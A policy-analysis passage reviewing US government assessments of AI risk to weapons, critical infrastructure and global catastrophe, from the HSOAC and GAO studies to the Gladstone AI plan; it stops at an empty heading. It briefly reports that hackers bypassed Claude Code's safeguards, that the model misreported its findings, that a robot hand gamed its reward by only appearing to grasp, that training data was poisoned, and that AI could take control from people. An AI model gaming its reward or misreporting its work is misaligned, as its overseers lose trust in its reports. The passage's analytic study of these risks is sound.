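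The policy office can therefore include AI in its assessments if its staff think it important, but neither the spending act nor the now-revoked 2023 order requires them to repeat the 2024 work. The department's scientists work separately, in the Science and Technology Directorate, where officials announced in September 2026 that they wanted to invest heavily in biosurveillance. According to Wilkinson (2026), in *DHS plans 'large investments' in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities*, they plan new testing and evaluation sites, partnerships with industry and new posts to lead the work. They told Graham (2026), in *DHS exploring new biosurveillance capabilities as biological threats evolve, officials say*, that they had to rethink how they detect biological agents because of emerging technologies. Better detection would help whether or not an attacker had used AI, but only once there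 was a biological agent to detect.

The arrangement may not last, because the administration has proposed another reorganisation of DHS headquarters for fiscal year 2027. It would merge the management and intelligence divisions into the Office of the Secretary, where the risk assessors now work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis*. Based on AFCEA's summary, the same request also appears to put several of the old office's budget lines under CISA, including one for countering weapons of mass destruction. Congress rejected a transfer to CISA when it was first proposed.

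## Assessments of attacks on critical infrastructure

In April 2024, while the CWMD Office was finishing its report on weapons, two other documents written in or for DHS dealt with critical infrastructure, which federal law defines as systems so vital that losing them would seriously damage the country's security, economy, public health or safety. Federal policy divides these systems into 16 sectors, including energy, water, dams, health care, financial services and food. Private companies own a large share of them, so an assessment is of little use unless it also reaches people outside government.

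### A ten-year analysis by HSOAC

One of the documents was *Artificial Intelligence and Critical Infrastructure*, by Daniel Gerstein and Erin Leidy of HSOAC, the research centre that RAND runs for DHS. It is part of a series that, according to RAND, examines how emerging technologies affect the department's missions. Another report in the series, *Emerging Technology and Risk Analysis* (Gerstein, Espinosa and Leidy, 2024), assessed the risk of a pandemic from an engineered virus.

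The method has two stages. In the first, the analysts estimate how available a technology will be over the next ten years. A summary for librarians and publishers, NISO's *Artificial Intelligence and Critical Infrastructure (Rand Analysis)*, lists the five factors they consider:

- the maturity of the science and technology
- uses, demand and market forces
- resources
- policy, legal, ethical and regulatory obstacles
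- accessibility, or how easily people can get hold of the technology

The analysts also ask how each factor will change during the ten years. The series' report on drone swarms, RAND's *Emerging Technology and Risk Analysis*, divides the decade into the next three years, years three to five and years five to ten. The analysts found that AI's maturity depends on progress in several other fields, including computing hardware, chip manufacturing, robotics and the ability to collect and protect data. A shortage of advanced chips, for example, could hold back a use of AI that already works in the laboratory.

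In the second stage, the analysts write scenarios and examine the threat, vulnerability and consequence in each. In a scenario, the operator may use AI to monitor and control a facility, or an adversary may use it to attack one. The first stage is relevant to both uses, because an attacker can also obtain a product that is cheap and easy to get.

Gerstein and Leidy drew on writing about smart cities for evidence. These cities use sensors and software to run services such as transport, energy and waste collection. *Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*, on the technology site prog.world, explains that they treated smart cities as an early model of how AI would enter infrastructure in general. This is a sensible way to predict where operators will install AI, but it is weaker evidence about attackers, because their plans do not depend on city planners.

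### An electricity grid as a worked case

One of the report's examples is the power grid. AI can help manage a grid by learning from patterns of electricity use and forecasting demand accurately, but the added connections also give hackers more ways to break in. An invented electricity company shows how an analyst might apply both stages to this example.

The electricity company wants software that forecasts the next day's demand for power. The technology is mature, and interest in it is strong because a better forecast saves fuel. The company has enough money and data, although a small town's utility might need several more years. Regulators must approve the spending and the use of customers' meter readings, which causes some delay. The software is easy to obtain because several firms sell it. The analyst concludes that most large electricity companies will have it within five years.

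The threat in this scenario is a criminal gang that wants to extort money and uses AI to write convincing messages to the company's staff. The vulnerability is that the forecast relies on data from thousands of connected devices, and the staff have stopped checking it. The consequences depend on how wrong the forecast is. A small error costs the company money because it has to buy extra power at short notice. A large error on a very hot day could cause blackouts, which would also affect water pumps and hospitals.

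The analyst then repeats the exercise for later years. At first an engineer reads the forecast and decides what to do. Seven years on, the software may order the power itself, so the same false forecast would do more damage before anyone noticed. The gang's tools would have improved too. This agrees with the paper's conclusion, as prog.world reports it, that the problems will accumulate as cities use more AI and as bad actors grow in number and ability.

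Keeping the factors separate helps show who can act. The company can do little about the gang's intentions, but it can compare the forecast with a simpler one and keep an engineer in charge of large purchases. A regulator could require both precautions as a condition of approval.

### The forecast that AI would stay narrow

Gerstein and Leidy distinguished three levels of AI. Artificial narrow intelligence (ANI) handles particular tasks, artificial general intelligence matches people at most mental work, and artificial superintelligence exceeds them. They predicted that after ten years, in about 2034, AI would "very likely still only have achieved ANI".

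There was already reason for doubt in 2024. According to prog.world, AI had overtaken people at recognising images and speech and at understanding language, and had reached roughly 85 to 98 per cent of human ability at basic mathematics, writing code and common sense. Separate narrow systems could have produced those results, but the same account also discussed GPT-4, a single model released by OpenAI in March 2023 that could write code, solve mathematics problems and answer questions about nearly any subject.

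By 2026 the forecast had proved wrong on the point that matters most for infrastructure. Developers now sell general-purpose agents, which pursue a goal through many steps and use other software to do so. According to Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*, the AI company Anthropic judged in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had bypassed the safeguards of Claude Code, the company's agent for ordinary programming work, and used it to run a hacking campaign. In its cyber strategy of March 2026, the White House promised to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" to defend networks and disrupt attackers.

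These agents can write software, plan an operation and carry it out, but the forecast's three levels had no place for a system that is general but uneven. Whether the agents count as artificial general intelligence depends on the definition, and definitions vary widely. Defending the forecast on the grounds that they do not count would require classing them as narrow, despite all they can do.

The 2025 campaign had limits. IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks* points out that most of its components were commercial or open-source, and that AI let the attackers exploit familiar weaknesses, such as default passwords and missing security updates, on a larger scale. The model also sometimes overstated its findings or made up data. Basic security would have helped, and it remains the cheapest precaution. The model's unreliability is less reassuring, because developers have since released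 much more capable models.

Estimates of the threat depend on whether attackers have narrow tools or general agents. A narrow tool helps an expert with one part of an attack, so the number of experts still limits the number of serious attacks. *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) gives three reasons why cyberattacks have rarely had broad and lasting effects: attackers struggled to predict what their operations would do, to work within complicated secrecy rules and to assemble enough experts. Agents most directly address the shortage of experts. They may help less with prediction, because a power station's response depends on equipment and people that the attacker cannot easily observe.

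Gerstein and Leidy foresaw many of the tasks that attackers would give to AI, including reconnaissance, searching for software flaws, writing malware that evades detection and deceiving staff. But they wrongly expected separate tools for those tasks for another ten years. A government that relied on this forecast would have needed to revise its plans within two years.

### The guidelines of April 2024

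DHS itself published the other document, a set of safety and security guidelines for infrastructure owners and operators, on 29 April 2024. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 had required nine federal agencies, each responsible for one or more infrastructure sectors, to assess the risks of AI in their sectors within 90 days. They submitted their assessments by January 2024. CISA, the DHS agency for cybersecurity and infrastructure, looked for patterns across them, and DHS used the results to write the guidelines.

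The guidelines divide the risks into three kinds, which DHS (2024) describes as categories of "system-level risk". CISA had first set them out in its instructions to the agencies in late 2023:

- *Attacks using AI.* An attacker uses AI to plan, automate or enlarge a physical attack or a cyberattack, or to trick people into revealing sensitive information.
- *Attacks targeting AI systems.* An attacker manipulates the AI on which a facility relies.
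- *Failures in design and implementation.* The AI malfunctions because someone planned, built or installed it badly.

The first two correspond to the two meanings of counter-AI. The third involves no attacker, but it belongs in the same document because an operator may be unable to tell it from the second. Suppose a waterworks uses AI to decide when its pumps need repair, and the system starts to classify worn pumps as sound. An attacker may have tampered with its data, or an engineer may have replaced a sensor without telling anyone. Either way, the waterworks needs to notice the errors and have another way to inspect the pumps.

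DHS recommended a four-part strategy to reduce these risks. Nextgov/FCW traces the four parts to the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide published in January 2023 by the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The table uses the definitions in ADMIN Magazine's *DHS Releases New Guidelines for Securing Critical Infrastructure* (2024) and shows how each part would apply to the invented waterworks.

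| Part | What operators should do | Example at the waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Build an organisation that takes AI risk seriously | Name a manager with authority to switch the system off |
| Map | Understand where and how they use AI | List every AI system, including those inside purchased equipment |
| Measure | Find repeatable ways to assess and track the risks | Have an engineer inspect a sample of pumps each month and record the system's mistakes |
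| Manage | Decide which risks come first and put controls in place | Require a manual inspection before a pump goes without repair for a year |

In their assessments for DHS, the agencies also described more than 150 beneficial uses of AI by operators, from forecasting to physical security. Operators had adopted AI mainly for work that was already partly automated, and expected to use it for more complex work later. The agencies consistently thought that adversaries would use AI to expand and improve their existing methods of cyberattack. The suggested precautions included ordinary good practice, such as training staff and preparing for incidents, and measures specific to AI, such as checking models and their data and having people monitor automated processes.

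This advice is sound but very general, partly because it had to suit both banks and dams. Under "manage", operators are meant to deal with the most important risks first. This is where they most need help, but the assessments behind the guidelines had not established how large any of the risks were.

### What the auditors found

The GAO, Congress's auditor, published its review of those assessments, *Artificial Intelligence*, in December 2024. The review checked all 17 assessments, which covered the 16 sectors and one subsector, against six activities that GAO had drawn from federal guidance and discussed with experts, including some at DHS. None fully covered all six.

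| What the auditors looked for | Result among the 17 assessments |
|---|---|
| A description of the method | 15 complete, 2 partial |
| The uses of AI in the sector | 17 complete |
| The potential risks, including threat, vulnerability, likelihood and impact | 16 partial, 1 missing |
| The level of each risk, combining likelihood with impact | None complete |
| Measures to reduce the risks | 16 complete, 1 missing |
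| Which measure addresses which risk | 7 partial, 10 missing |

The agencies made good lists but did a poor job of relating the items on them to one another. Only one assessment gave the likelihood of any risk. Without a likelihood, an agency cannot work out the level of a risk, so it has little basis for deciding which precautions matter most. In one assessment, the agency discussed the risks of using AI to configure and run networks and said there were several strategies for keeping networks reliable, but did not name any. Other assessments were more concrete, including one that recommended backup systems and a switch for shutting down a compromised AI system.

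The agencies blamed the omissions on the 90-day deadline and the speed at which AI was changing. CISA officials added that the sectors had little historical data on AI for estimating risks. But the auditors found another cause in the department's template, which most of the agencies had followed. The template left out the same items that were missing from the assessments, namely the likelihood of a risk, its level, and the connection between risks and precautions.

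Agencies can fairly object that they lack the data to estimate likelihoods. An agency with no record of attacks on AI at dams would have to guess, and because GAO checked only whether an assessment contained each element, an invented probability could have passed. Even so, a rough ranking of the risks, with a note of the analysts' confidence, would have been more useful than no estimate, because an operator with money for only one precaution has to rank the risks anyway. CAISI now tests models' hacking ability, which can supply some of the missing evidence, but these tests measure what a model can do, not whether anyone will use it against a dam.

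CSET, the Georgetown research centre, reported on a workshop about AI risk in infrastructure and also concluded that AI would give operators better tools against cyber threats while introducing new threats. This agreement supports the general picture, but the auditors were asking which of those threats deserved attention first.

CISA improved the template in August 2024, asking agencies to define threats and vulnerabilities, link precautions to particular uses of AI and express some risks as percentages or rankings. Neither the new version nor a framework on AI in infrastructure that DHS issued that November fully covered likelihood. GAO therefore recommended only that DHS quickly fill the remaining gaps and share the result with all nine agencies. DHS agreed and promised to finish by 31 March 2025.

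Even that date would have been too late for the second round of assessments, which were due from the agencies by the end of January. On 20 January President Trump revoked the order that required these yearly assessments of AI in each sector.

As of February 2026, DHS had still not carried out the recommendation and expected to finish by 31 March 2027, two years after the original date. According to GAO, the department explained that a March 2025 executive order on state and local preparedness had led officials to review federal infrastructure policy. During the review, they paused work under NSM-22, the Biden memorandum that sets out the agencies' duties. They did not expect final guidance until June 2026, and agencies would then need time to plan.

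The review is a poor reason to delay improving the template, though it may justify delaying a new system of infrastructure protection. DHS and CISA produced the first version within about two months of the 2023 order, and the agencies could use an improved one whatever the review decided. Meanwhile, operators have been installing AI without the comparison of risks that the auditors wanted.

### RAND's framework for government decisions

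The RAND researchers Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025) argue in *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* that officials should assume malicious actors will use AI and should decide in advance how to choose a response. They accept that nobody knows the exact capabilities or timing, and do not try to predict when AI will be able to plan and carry out cyberattacks. Their framework consists of guiding questions about possible action in seven areas: private companies, diplomacy, law enforcement, finance, commerce, the military and intelligence.

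The Claude Code campaign, which became public in the same month as the study, illustrates how officials might go through those areas, though the questions and answers here are not RAND's. Officials would probably begin with Anthropic, because it controls the accounts, and ask whether it can close them and warn other developers and the organisations under attack. Both steps are quick, and neither requires proof of who was responsible.

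Intelligence agencies would then check the company's judgement that the group worked for the Chinese state. They would also ask whether the group could continue with a different model. If it could switch to one that anyone can download, closing its accounts would delay it only briefly, and officials would need to do more to protect the likely targets.

Most of the remaining options depend on knowing who carried out the attack. Diplomats could protest to Beijing and ask allies to do the same. Prosecutors could charge individual hackers, although a hacker who stays in China is unlikely to stand trial. The Treasury could freeze the assets of firms that helped, and the Commerce Department could restrict those firms' access to American technology. Military cyber units could disrupt the hackers' servers.

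These options can interfere with one another. An indictment reveals some of what the intelligence agencies know, which may help the group hide. A military operation could destroy evidence or provoke retaliation against American infrastructure. Officials will have little time to resolve these conflicts during an attack, so it makes sense to work through them beforehand.

The framework does not rely on a date, so it should stay useful longer than HSOAC's forecast. But because it is a list of possible responses, it can't replace an estimate of risk. To decide whether to spend the next $10 million on water or on electricity, an official still needs someone to judge how likely and how serious attacks on each would be.

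Hodgson and colleagues also recommend that the government keep rehearsing scenarios, widen its access to AI expertise, make infrastructure more resilient and use AI responsibly in its own cyber defences. Resilience is the safest of these investments, since backup equipment and practised staff also help against storms and ordinary hackers. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate RAND crisis exercise whose participants also gave priority to resilient infrastructure and to a detailed response plan prepared in advance.

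RAND's public summary of the framework does not name a sponsor, so readers cannot tell from it whether a government client chose the question, as DHS offices do when they commission work from HSOAC.

### The centre that NIST set up with MITRE

On 22 December 2025 NIST announced the AI Economic Security Center to Secure U.S. Critical Infrastructure from Cyberthreats. MITRE, a non-profit that runs several federally funded research centres, operates the centre. NIST is investing $20 million in this centre and a companion centre for manufacturing, but has not said how much each receives.

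The centre's main job is to build defences. According to MITRE (2025), it will work on detecting threats as they occur, automating the response, predicting failures and searching large amounts of data for new risks. It can draw on MITRE's experience of running the National Cybersecurity FFRDC for NIST, and on several public tools, including ATT&CK, a catalogue of hackers' methods, and ATLAS, a similar catalogue for attacks on AI systems.

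NIST also expects the centres to evaluate technology, address adversaries' use of AI and reduce the risks of relying on insecure AI. These tasks cover at least the first two kinds of risk in the 2024 guidelines. But the emphasis has moved from asking operators to be careful with AI to encouraging them to adopt it, in line with the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025.

NIST gave no examples of specific projects at the launch, as Cybersecurity Dive noted. By August 2026 it had described a more definite plan, a two-year effort to develop AI agents that detect and repair cyber threats very quickly in power grids, telecommunications, water treatment, finance and health care. The work is part of the Genesis Mission, a White House programme to speed up science and engineering with AI. The companion centre has a target that outsiders can check, a tenfold increase in the capacity to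 produce drones. NIST has announced no comparable figure for the infrastructure centre, such as a reduction in the time it takes to contain an intrusion, so it will be harder to judge whether the money was well spent.

Speed is a good reason to use agents for defence. If attackers automate their work, a small utility's security staff may be unable to keep up, and many such teams are already short of money. But an agent that can disconnect equipment can disconnect the wrong equipment within seconds, and an attacker might try to provoke it into doing so.

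Andrew Lohn, a senior fellow at CSET who formerly worked at the National Security Council, told Cybersecurity Dive that AI is much less reliable than the components infrastructure engineers are used to. He said existing standards are based on the assumption that people fail but machines do not. Engineers use devices such as cockpit alarms to compensate for human error, and Lohn wants them to develop equivalents for AI, which does not always fail in the same ways as people. Nick Reese, a former DHS official who now works for a company that stress-tests AI, wants the centre to focus on how people interact with these systems, since most existing tests measure only the model's performance. In effect, both recommend treating failures of design, the third kind of risk, as seriously as attacks.

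The success of the centre's agents will also depend on the people who run the equipment. In CyberScoop's *NIST, MITRE announce $20 million research effort on AI cybersecurity*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio said that technologists too often build such centres for other technologists and leave out the people who run power grids and water systems. He wanted the centre to put water and power first and give their operators a real say. MITRE promised to work with industry and aimed for a very large improvement within three years. NIST's August announcement includes water and power in the plan but names no utility as a partner.

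## The catastrophic risk assessment ordered by Congress

In the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, Congress ordered another DHS assessment that covers AI. The Act stays in force until Congress changes it, whereas Executive Order 14110, the basis for the assessments of weapons and infrastructure, lasted only until the next president took office. HSOAC carried out the assessment and treated AI as one of six dangers that could set back or end civilisation.

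### What the law requires

In June 2022, Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced the first version, the U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022). According to ProPublica's summary, it would have had the president set up an interagency committee and carry out the assessment. That December, Congress passed a different version as part of the annual defence act, which dropped the committee and gave the task to the secretary of homeland security and the head of FEMA, the federal disaster agency. They must coordinate with senior officials from across the government, including the Pentagon, the Energy Department and NASA. The secretary gained no new powers beyond the duty to coordinate this work.

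Title 6 of the U.S. Code (Domestic Security) counts a risk as existential only if it could lead to human extinction. Global catastrophic risk is broader, covering events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose work started much of the academic research on the subject, defines existential risk more broadly to include any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. His definition could cover a future in which people survived but machines made every important decision, which could only be a global catastrophe under the Act.

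The law gives as examples pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, sudden and severe climate change, and threats from "emerging technologies". It does not name AI, but HSOAC took "emerging technologies" to mean AI and synthetic biology, and covered synthetic biology under pandemics.

The secretary had to report to Congress by 23 December 2023 and must do so again every ten years. Each report must contain expert estimates of the combined risk over the next 30 years, with likelihood and consequences given separately. It must also give estimates for the most worrying threats, where such estimates are "reasonably feasible and credible". Finally, it must forecast whether the risk will rise or fall over the next ten years and recommend legislation if necessary.

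After the assessment, the secretary must add an annex to each of the government's interagency disaster plans, setting out a strategy for protecting civilians in a catastrophe. FEMA must then lead a national exercise within a year to test the strategy. The secretary has another year after the exercise to report the lessons to Congress.

### An assessment from published research

DHS's Science and Technology Directorate and FEMA commissioned the study from HSOAC. RAND introduced it to newsletter readers in *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* on 31 October 2024, ten months after the legal deadline.

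In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) relied on published, unclassified research and did not convene a panel of experts. On 11 September 2023 they searched databases for English-language articles from roughly the previous ten years, along with government and private reports. Six teams, one for each hazard, then reviewed the results. They added some later work, but most of the evidence on AI was more than a year old when the assessment came out.

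Each team answered the same questions about how the harm could arise, what it would do, how the risk might change and what could reduce it. They considered four kinds of consequence: deaths, damage to ecosystems, disruption of economies and governments, and loss of human capabilities such as health and control over one's surroundings. They argued that counting only deaths would miss disasters that kill relatively few people but still bring civil society to a halt.

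The assessment gave likelihoods as numbers where possible. It had no numerical score for the quality of evidence, which it described in words and showed on a chart where the hazards were placed by judgement.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence | Expected change in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Little data and little rigorous modelling | Increase, of unknown size |
| Asteroids and comets | From once a century to once in 10 million years, depending on size | Craters and astronomical observations | None, or a decrease |
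| Supervolcanoes | About once in 15,000 years | Clear evidence of past eruptions, but an incomplete record | None |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century range from negligible to over 80% | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less so | Increase |
| Climate change | Warming of 2°C likely; more than 4°C under 1% | Good near-term temperature forecasts, weaker later ones | Increase |
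| Pandemics | No single figure | Strong for natural outbreaks, little for accidents and engineered diseases | Increase |

### Asteroids, nuclear war and the missing number for AI

The usual method works well for asteroids, for which there is a record. Willis and colleagues estimate that an object about 30 metres across, large enough to devastate a city-sized area, hits Earth about once a century. One about 300 metres across, which could devastate a country, hits about every 100,000 years, and one about 3 kilometres across, with global effects, hits about every 10 million years.

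These intervals are easy to convert to the 30-year period in the law. If the chance of an impact in any one year is *p*, the chance of at least one in 30 years is:

1 − (1 − *p*)³⁰

For the smallest of the three, *p* is 0.01 and the result is about 26 per cent. The result is about 0.03 per cent for the middle one and about 0.0003 per cent, or three in a million, for the largest. Most objects of the smallest size would come down over sea or thinly populated land, so the 26 per cent figure is less alarming than it sounds.

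The margin of error is also fairly clear. The intervals could be wrong by a factor of about two, so the true figure for the middle size probably lies between 0.015 and 0.06 per cent. Observations can also give a better estimate than the average alone. Astronomers have found most of the asteroids more than a kilometre across that could hit Earth, and none is a danger for at least a century. Comets are harder to spot in time, but they account for less than 1 per cent of the combined risk of an impact.

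Estimates of the damage from an asteroid impact are based on physics. An asteroid about 60 metres across that struck near a medium-sized American city would release as much energy as an 11-megaton nuclear weapon and would probably kill tens of thousands of people.

Nuclear war is an intermediate case. The mathematician Martin Hellman puts the chance of one at around 1 per cent a year, or about 26 per cent over 30 years. That is the same as for the small asteroid, but the nuclear estimate is much less reliable. Hellman's range is 0.3 to 3 per cent a year, which gives 9 to 60 per cent over 30 years. Analysts have studied the weapons thoroughly, but they have almost no history of nuclear war from which to calculate a rate.

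Because there is no record of AI catastrophes, the only evidence is from surveys, several of which Willis and colleagues report. In 2016 and again in 2022, the median machine learning researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that advanced AI's long-run effect would be "extremely bad", for example human extinction. A similar survey in 2019 produced 2 per cent. In another study, 80 participants, 32 of them with expertise in AI, put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 at 5 per cent. These figures are specialists' beliefs, which no one can check against observations, and "long-run" could mean 30 years or 300.

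The team therefore called the risk *deeply uncertain*. This is a technical term for cases in which analysts do not know, or cannot agree on, which forces will shape the future, how likely the outcomes are or how to value them. The team also considered structured elicitation, a formal way of collecting experts' probabilities, but thought it would probably be inadequate for such a new danger.

The team's caution is reasonable, but Congress asked for a combined 30-year estimate and did not make that request conditional on feasibility. The team concluded only that the overall risk had been increasing and would probably continue to increase. That conclusion gives an official dividing a budget between vaccines and AI safety as little help as the sector assessments that GAO criticised.

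### AI as an amplifier of other dangers

Nidhi Kalra and Emily Lathrop, who handled AI for the project, note that AI, unlike an asteroid, has no physical force of its own. It makes other dangers worse, "like pouring gas on a fire". This can happen when a malicious person uses AI to cause a catastrophe, or when an AI system that controls something important fails or pursues the wrong goal.

Adversaries matter in both cases. They can use AI to obtain technical knowledge or spread convincing lies, and they can attack AI systems that other people rely on. Researchers have corrupted a model by tampering with only 0.1 per cent of its training data. Kalra and Lathrop sensibly argue that knowledge from AI empowers attackers only if they could not get it elsewhere and if lack of information was their main obstacle. This is close to the definition of uplift, but they do not measure it.

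AI systems can also go wrong without an attacker. In a 2017 experiment, researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. They rewarded it when a human observer judged that it had succeeded, so the hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, where it only appeared to be grasping it. Such errors are harder to find in a system whose workings nobody can explain, and people tend to trust automated advice more than they should.

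*Nuclear war.* The simplest scenario is that a badly designed AI system launches a weapon by itself, which is also the least likely according to the assessment. It is more likely that software wrongly reports an incoming attack, because of a fault or enemy interference, and a leader orders retaliation. A government might also start a war deliberately if it trusted AI to help it find and destroy all its rival's weapons in a first strike. Even outside nuclear systems, AI could raise the risk by improving military deception, which could increase mistrust between rivals.

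AI might help someone design a disease that could cause a pandemic. The chapter's evidence for this is weaker than its evidence for some other points, because its main example is research on toxic chemicals, which do not spread from person to person. Kalra and Lathrop also note, as Callahan did in the CWMD Office's report, that making a substance is much harder than designing it.

*Infrastructure and the economy.* In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in a day because of faulty software, and financial companies that depend on AI could lose more before anyone could intervene. Attackers could also mislead the AI that protects or manages a power grid. Whether such a failure became a global catastrophe would depend mostly on how fragile and interconnected the systems already were.

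The amplifier idea is useful because it draws attention to existing weak points, such as the few minutes a leader has to judge a missile warning. It also lets the analysts discuss AI without first settling how intelligent it will become. But they do not call AI a likely cause of catastrophe, and they found "simply inadequate evidence" that its effects on these other dangers would amount to a global catastrophic risk within the period they studied.

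### Loss of human control

Kalra and Lathrop are most sceptical that a highly capable AI might take power from people. They call its likelihood over a century "unknowable" and find "no compelling evidence" that it could happen within 30 years. They also ask what such a system would do to cause a catastrophe, and regard the existing answers as thought experiments.

Asking for a specific chain of events is fair, but the 30-year judgement has less support. The analysts cite an article about AI consciousness and a paper that questions whether language models gain new abilities suddenly. However, a system could escape control without being conscious, and steady progress over 30 years could take AI as far as sudden jumps would. A lack of evidence for an event also does not establish that it is improbable, particularly in a field they call deeply uncertain.

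The judgement is also dated. Like Gerstein and Leidy in their infrastructure study, Kalra and Lathrop classed the AI of the time as narrow, although they also described the newest models as general-purpose. General-purpose agents are now on sale, which removes one reason for putting off the question of whether people will lose control of AI, though it does not prove that they will. Kalra and Lathrop expected AI risk to grow over the decade as systems became more capable and more widely used, but could not say by how much. The law does not require another assessment until December 2033.

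### The proposed measures

Most of the measures aim at prevention. Developers would build and test systems to be safe and secure, and governments would assess the risks of each use separately, starting with nuclear weapons, biotechnology and critical infrastructure. People would keep control of decisions in these areas, monitor AI after its release and be able to change it or restore an earlier version. The assessment also lists a pause in AI development until safety rules are in place.

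The team acknowledges that some of this is difficult because errors may be hard to detect, retraining a model sometimes hides a fault without removing it, and the best way to monitor systems remains an open question. It also notes that a company can profit from a model without bearing the consequences of its mistakes. The team welcomed steps including Executive Order 14110, which required developers to share safety test results with the government.

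The team treated response and recovery as "not applicable" to AI, because nobody knows what form an AI catastrophe would take. This is hard to reconcile with their description of AI as an amplifier. If AI makes a pandemic or a nuclear war more likely, the medical supplies and food stocks they recommend for those disasters also prepare for AI's effects. Setting aside response and recovery is also hard to reconcile with the Act, since the strategy Congress wanted is mostly about looking after people once a catastrophe has happened.

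For all six hazards, Willis and colleagues recommend making detailed plans where the evidence is good and funding research where it is not. For AI and other poorly understood dangers, they want officials to test their plans against many scenarios and choose measures that work tolerably well in most of them.

### Objections and the team's caveats

Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist who writes about disasters and climate policy, called the assessment "well done" two weeks after its release. He was most interested in its treatment of climate change. *Global Existential Risks* (Pielke, 2024) concludes from the assessment that climate change is not an existential risk and that its dangers are local and regional, not global. It cites a passage that gives the death of a quarter of humanity, about 2 billion people, as one possible threshold for a catastrophic health risk. The assessment's climate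 team found no study suggesting that a single event could kill that many.

Pielke's reading is well supported on extinction, but the rest of it goes further than the text. The passage he quotes on local and regional damage concerns any one effect of climate change, not several at once. Willis and colleagues also warn that warming of more than 4°C, though unlikely, could be catastrophic, and they class crossing major climate thresholds as a global danger. Two billion deaths is also a very high cutoff, since another definition they use starts at 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage.

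The assessment expresses low confidence in anyone's understanding of how a catastrophe might lead to the collapse of civilisation or to extinction. This applies to AI as much as to climate. It stresses that low confidence is not the same as low probability, so "no compelling evidence" does not mean "safe".

Another objection is that talk of extinction draws money and attention away from harm that AI already does, such as invading privacy or deepening inequality. Willis and colleagues set this against the utilitarian argument that as many as 80 trillion people may live in the future, so even a small reduction in the risk of extinction is worth a great deal. They side with neither argument and prefer measures that supporters of both could accept, such as helping communities withstand disasters of any kind. This approach is practical for flood defences and hospitals, but less so for AI, where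 officials may have to choose between using scarce expertise on present harms or future ones.

### The unwritten response strategy

Under the U.S. Code, the strategy's planners must assume that the catastrophe has knocked out several kinds of infrastructure, left state and local governments largely unable to function and overwhelmed the usual disaster system. They must also assume that the armed forces are fighting elsewhere or cannot help much for some other reason. The federal government would still have to ensure that people had food, water, shelter, basic communications, health care and public safety.

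There is no public sign that DHS has written this strategy or that FEMA has tested it, though DHS may have an unpublished draft. The duty to write the strategy was still in force in September 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Enhanced Catastrophic Incident Annex*. A large preparedness drill, the National Level Exercise, began in April 2026. According to Legis1, a site that covers Congress, the exercise is meant to test whether federal, state and private organisations can coordinate a response. That is useful practice, but under the 2022 Act planners must not count on coordination with the states. Legis1 also reports a finding by congressional researchers that the government has no formal system for tracking the lessons of such exercises.

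The wording of the law is part of the problem. Congress set a date for the assessment but none for the annex, and the deadlines for the exercise and the final report start only when the previous step is complete. DHS can therefore postpone the annex, the exercise and the final report indefinitely without missing a deadline.

The way DHS handles new risks may also contribute. A case study of the department in the OECD's *Managing Emerging Critical Risks* describes no reliable process for turning findings about risk into plans and budgets. An official interviewed for the study complained that a separate series with RAND on emerging risks took three to four years to produce ten papers. According to the study, leaders also hesitate to take responsibility for a new risk without extra money, because they could be blamed if they failed. The Act gave the secretary this kind of responsibility, with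 almost no new powers.

FEMA's future has been in doubt for most of the period since the assessment. On the fourth day of his second term, President Trump called for the agency's dissolution in its current form, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The FEMA Act of 2025* (2026). His executive order of March 2025, which DHS later cited as a reason for delaying its infrastructure guidance, was meant to shift some responsibility for managing risks to state and local governments. MeriTalk reports that the order also called for a National Resilience Strategy within 90 days. In September 2026 Congress and the administration were still considering changes to FEMA that could give states a larger role, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Understanding State Capacity for Emergency Management* (2026). A smaller FEMA would find it harder to write and carry out the plan that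 the 2022 Act requires for a disaster in which states can no longer manage anything, though states may well manage ordinary floods and storms better than the federal government does.

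## The action plan commissioned by the State Department

In November 2022, a month before Congress ordered its assessment of global catastrophic risks, the State Department commissioned a study of AI alone from Gladstone AI, a company of four people. The company's action plan, published in March 2024, described AI as far more dangerous than HSOAC's assessment did later that year. The plan proposed that the government license the most advanced models and ban some.

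### A contract from the nonproliferation bureau

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the brothers who run Gladstone, began briefing officials on AI in 2021. Many officials agreed that the risks were serious but said that dealing with them was another team's responsibility, according to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*. Late that year the brothers interested the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which also deals with emerging technologies. In October 2022 the bureau invited bids for a report to help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. Gladstone won the $250,000 contract.

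The bureau therefore bought its assessment from a firm that had already briefed it on the danger, so it must have known roughly what to expect. Gladstone is an ordinary contractor, not a federally funded research centre. It describes itself as a for-profit company that earns most of its revenue from government and deliberately takes no money from venture capitalists or donors (Gladstone AI, 2024).

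*Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) describes thirteen months of work and conversations with more than 200 people, including American, British and Canadian officials, people at cloud companies and AI safety organisations, and contacts, some of them informal, at the leading laboratories. In GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*, Jeremie Harris adds that the team also sought out sceptics, and that weapons experts from several agencies red-teamed the recommendations in workshops.

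The State Department received the 247-page action plan on 26 February 2024. In *On the Gladstone Report*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) counted 284 pages in the public version, or 161 without the acknowledgements and references.

### The argument and its evidence

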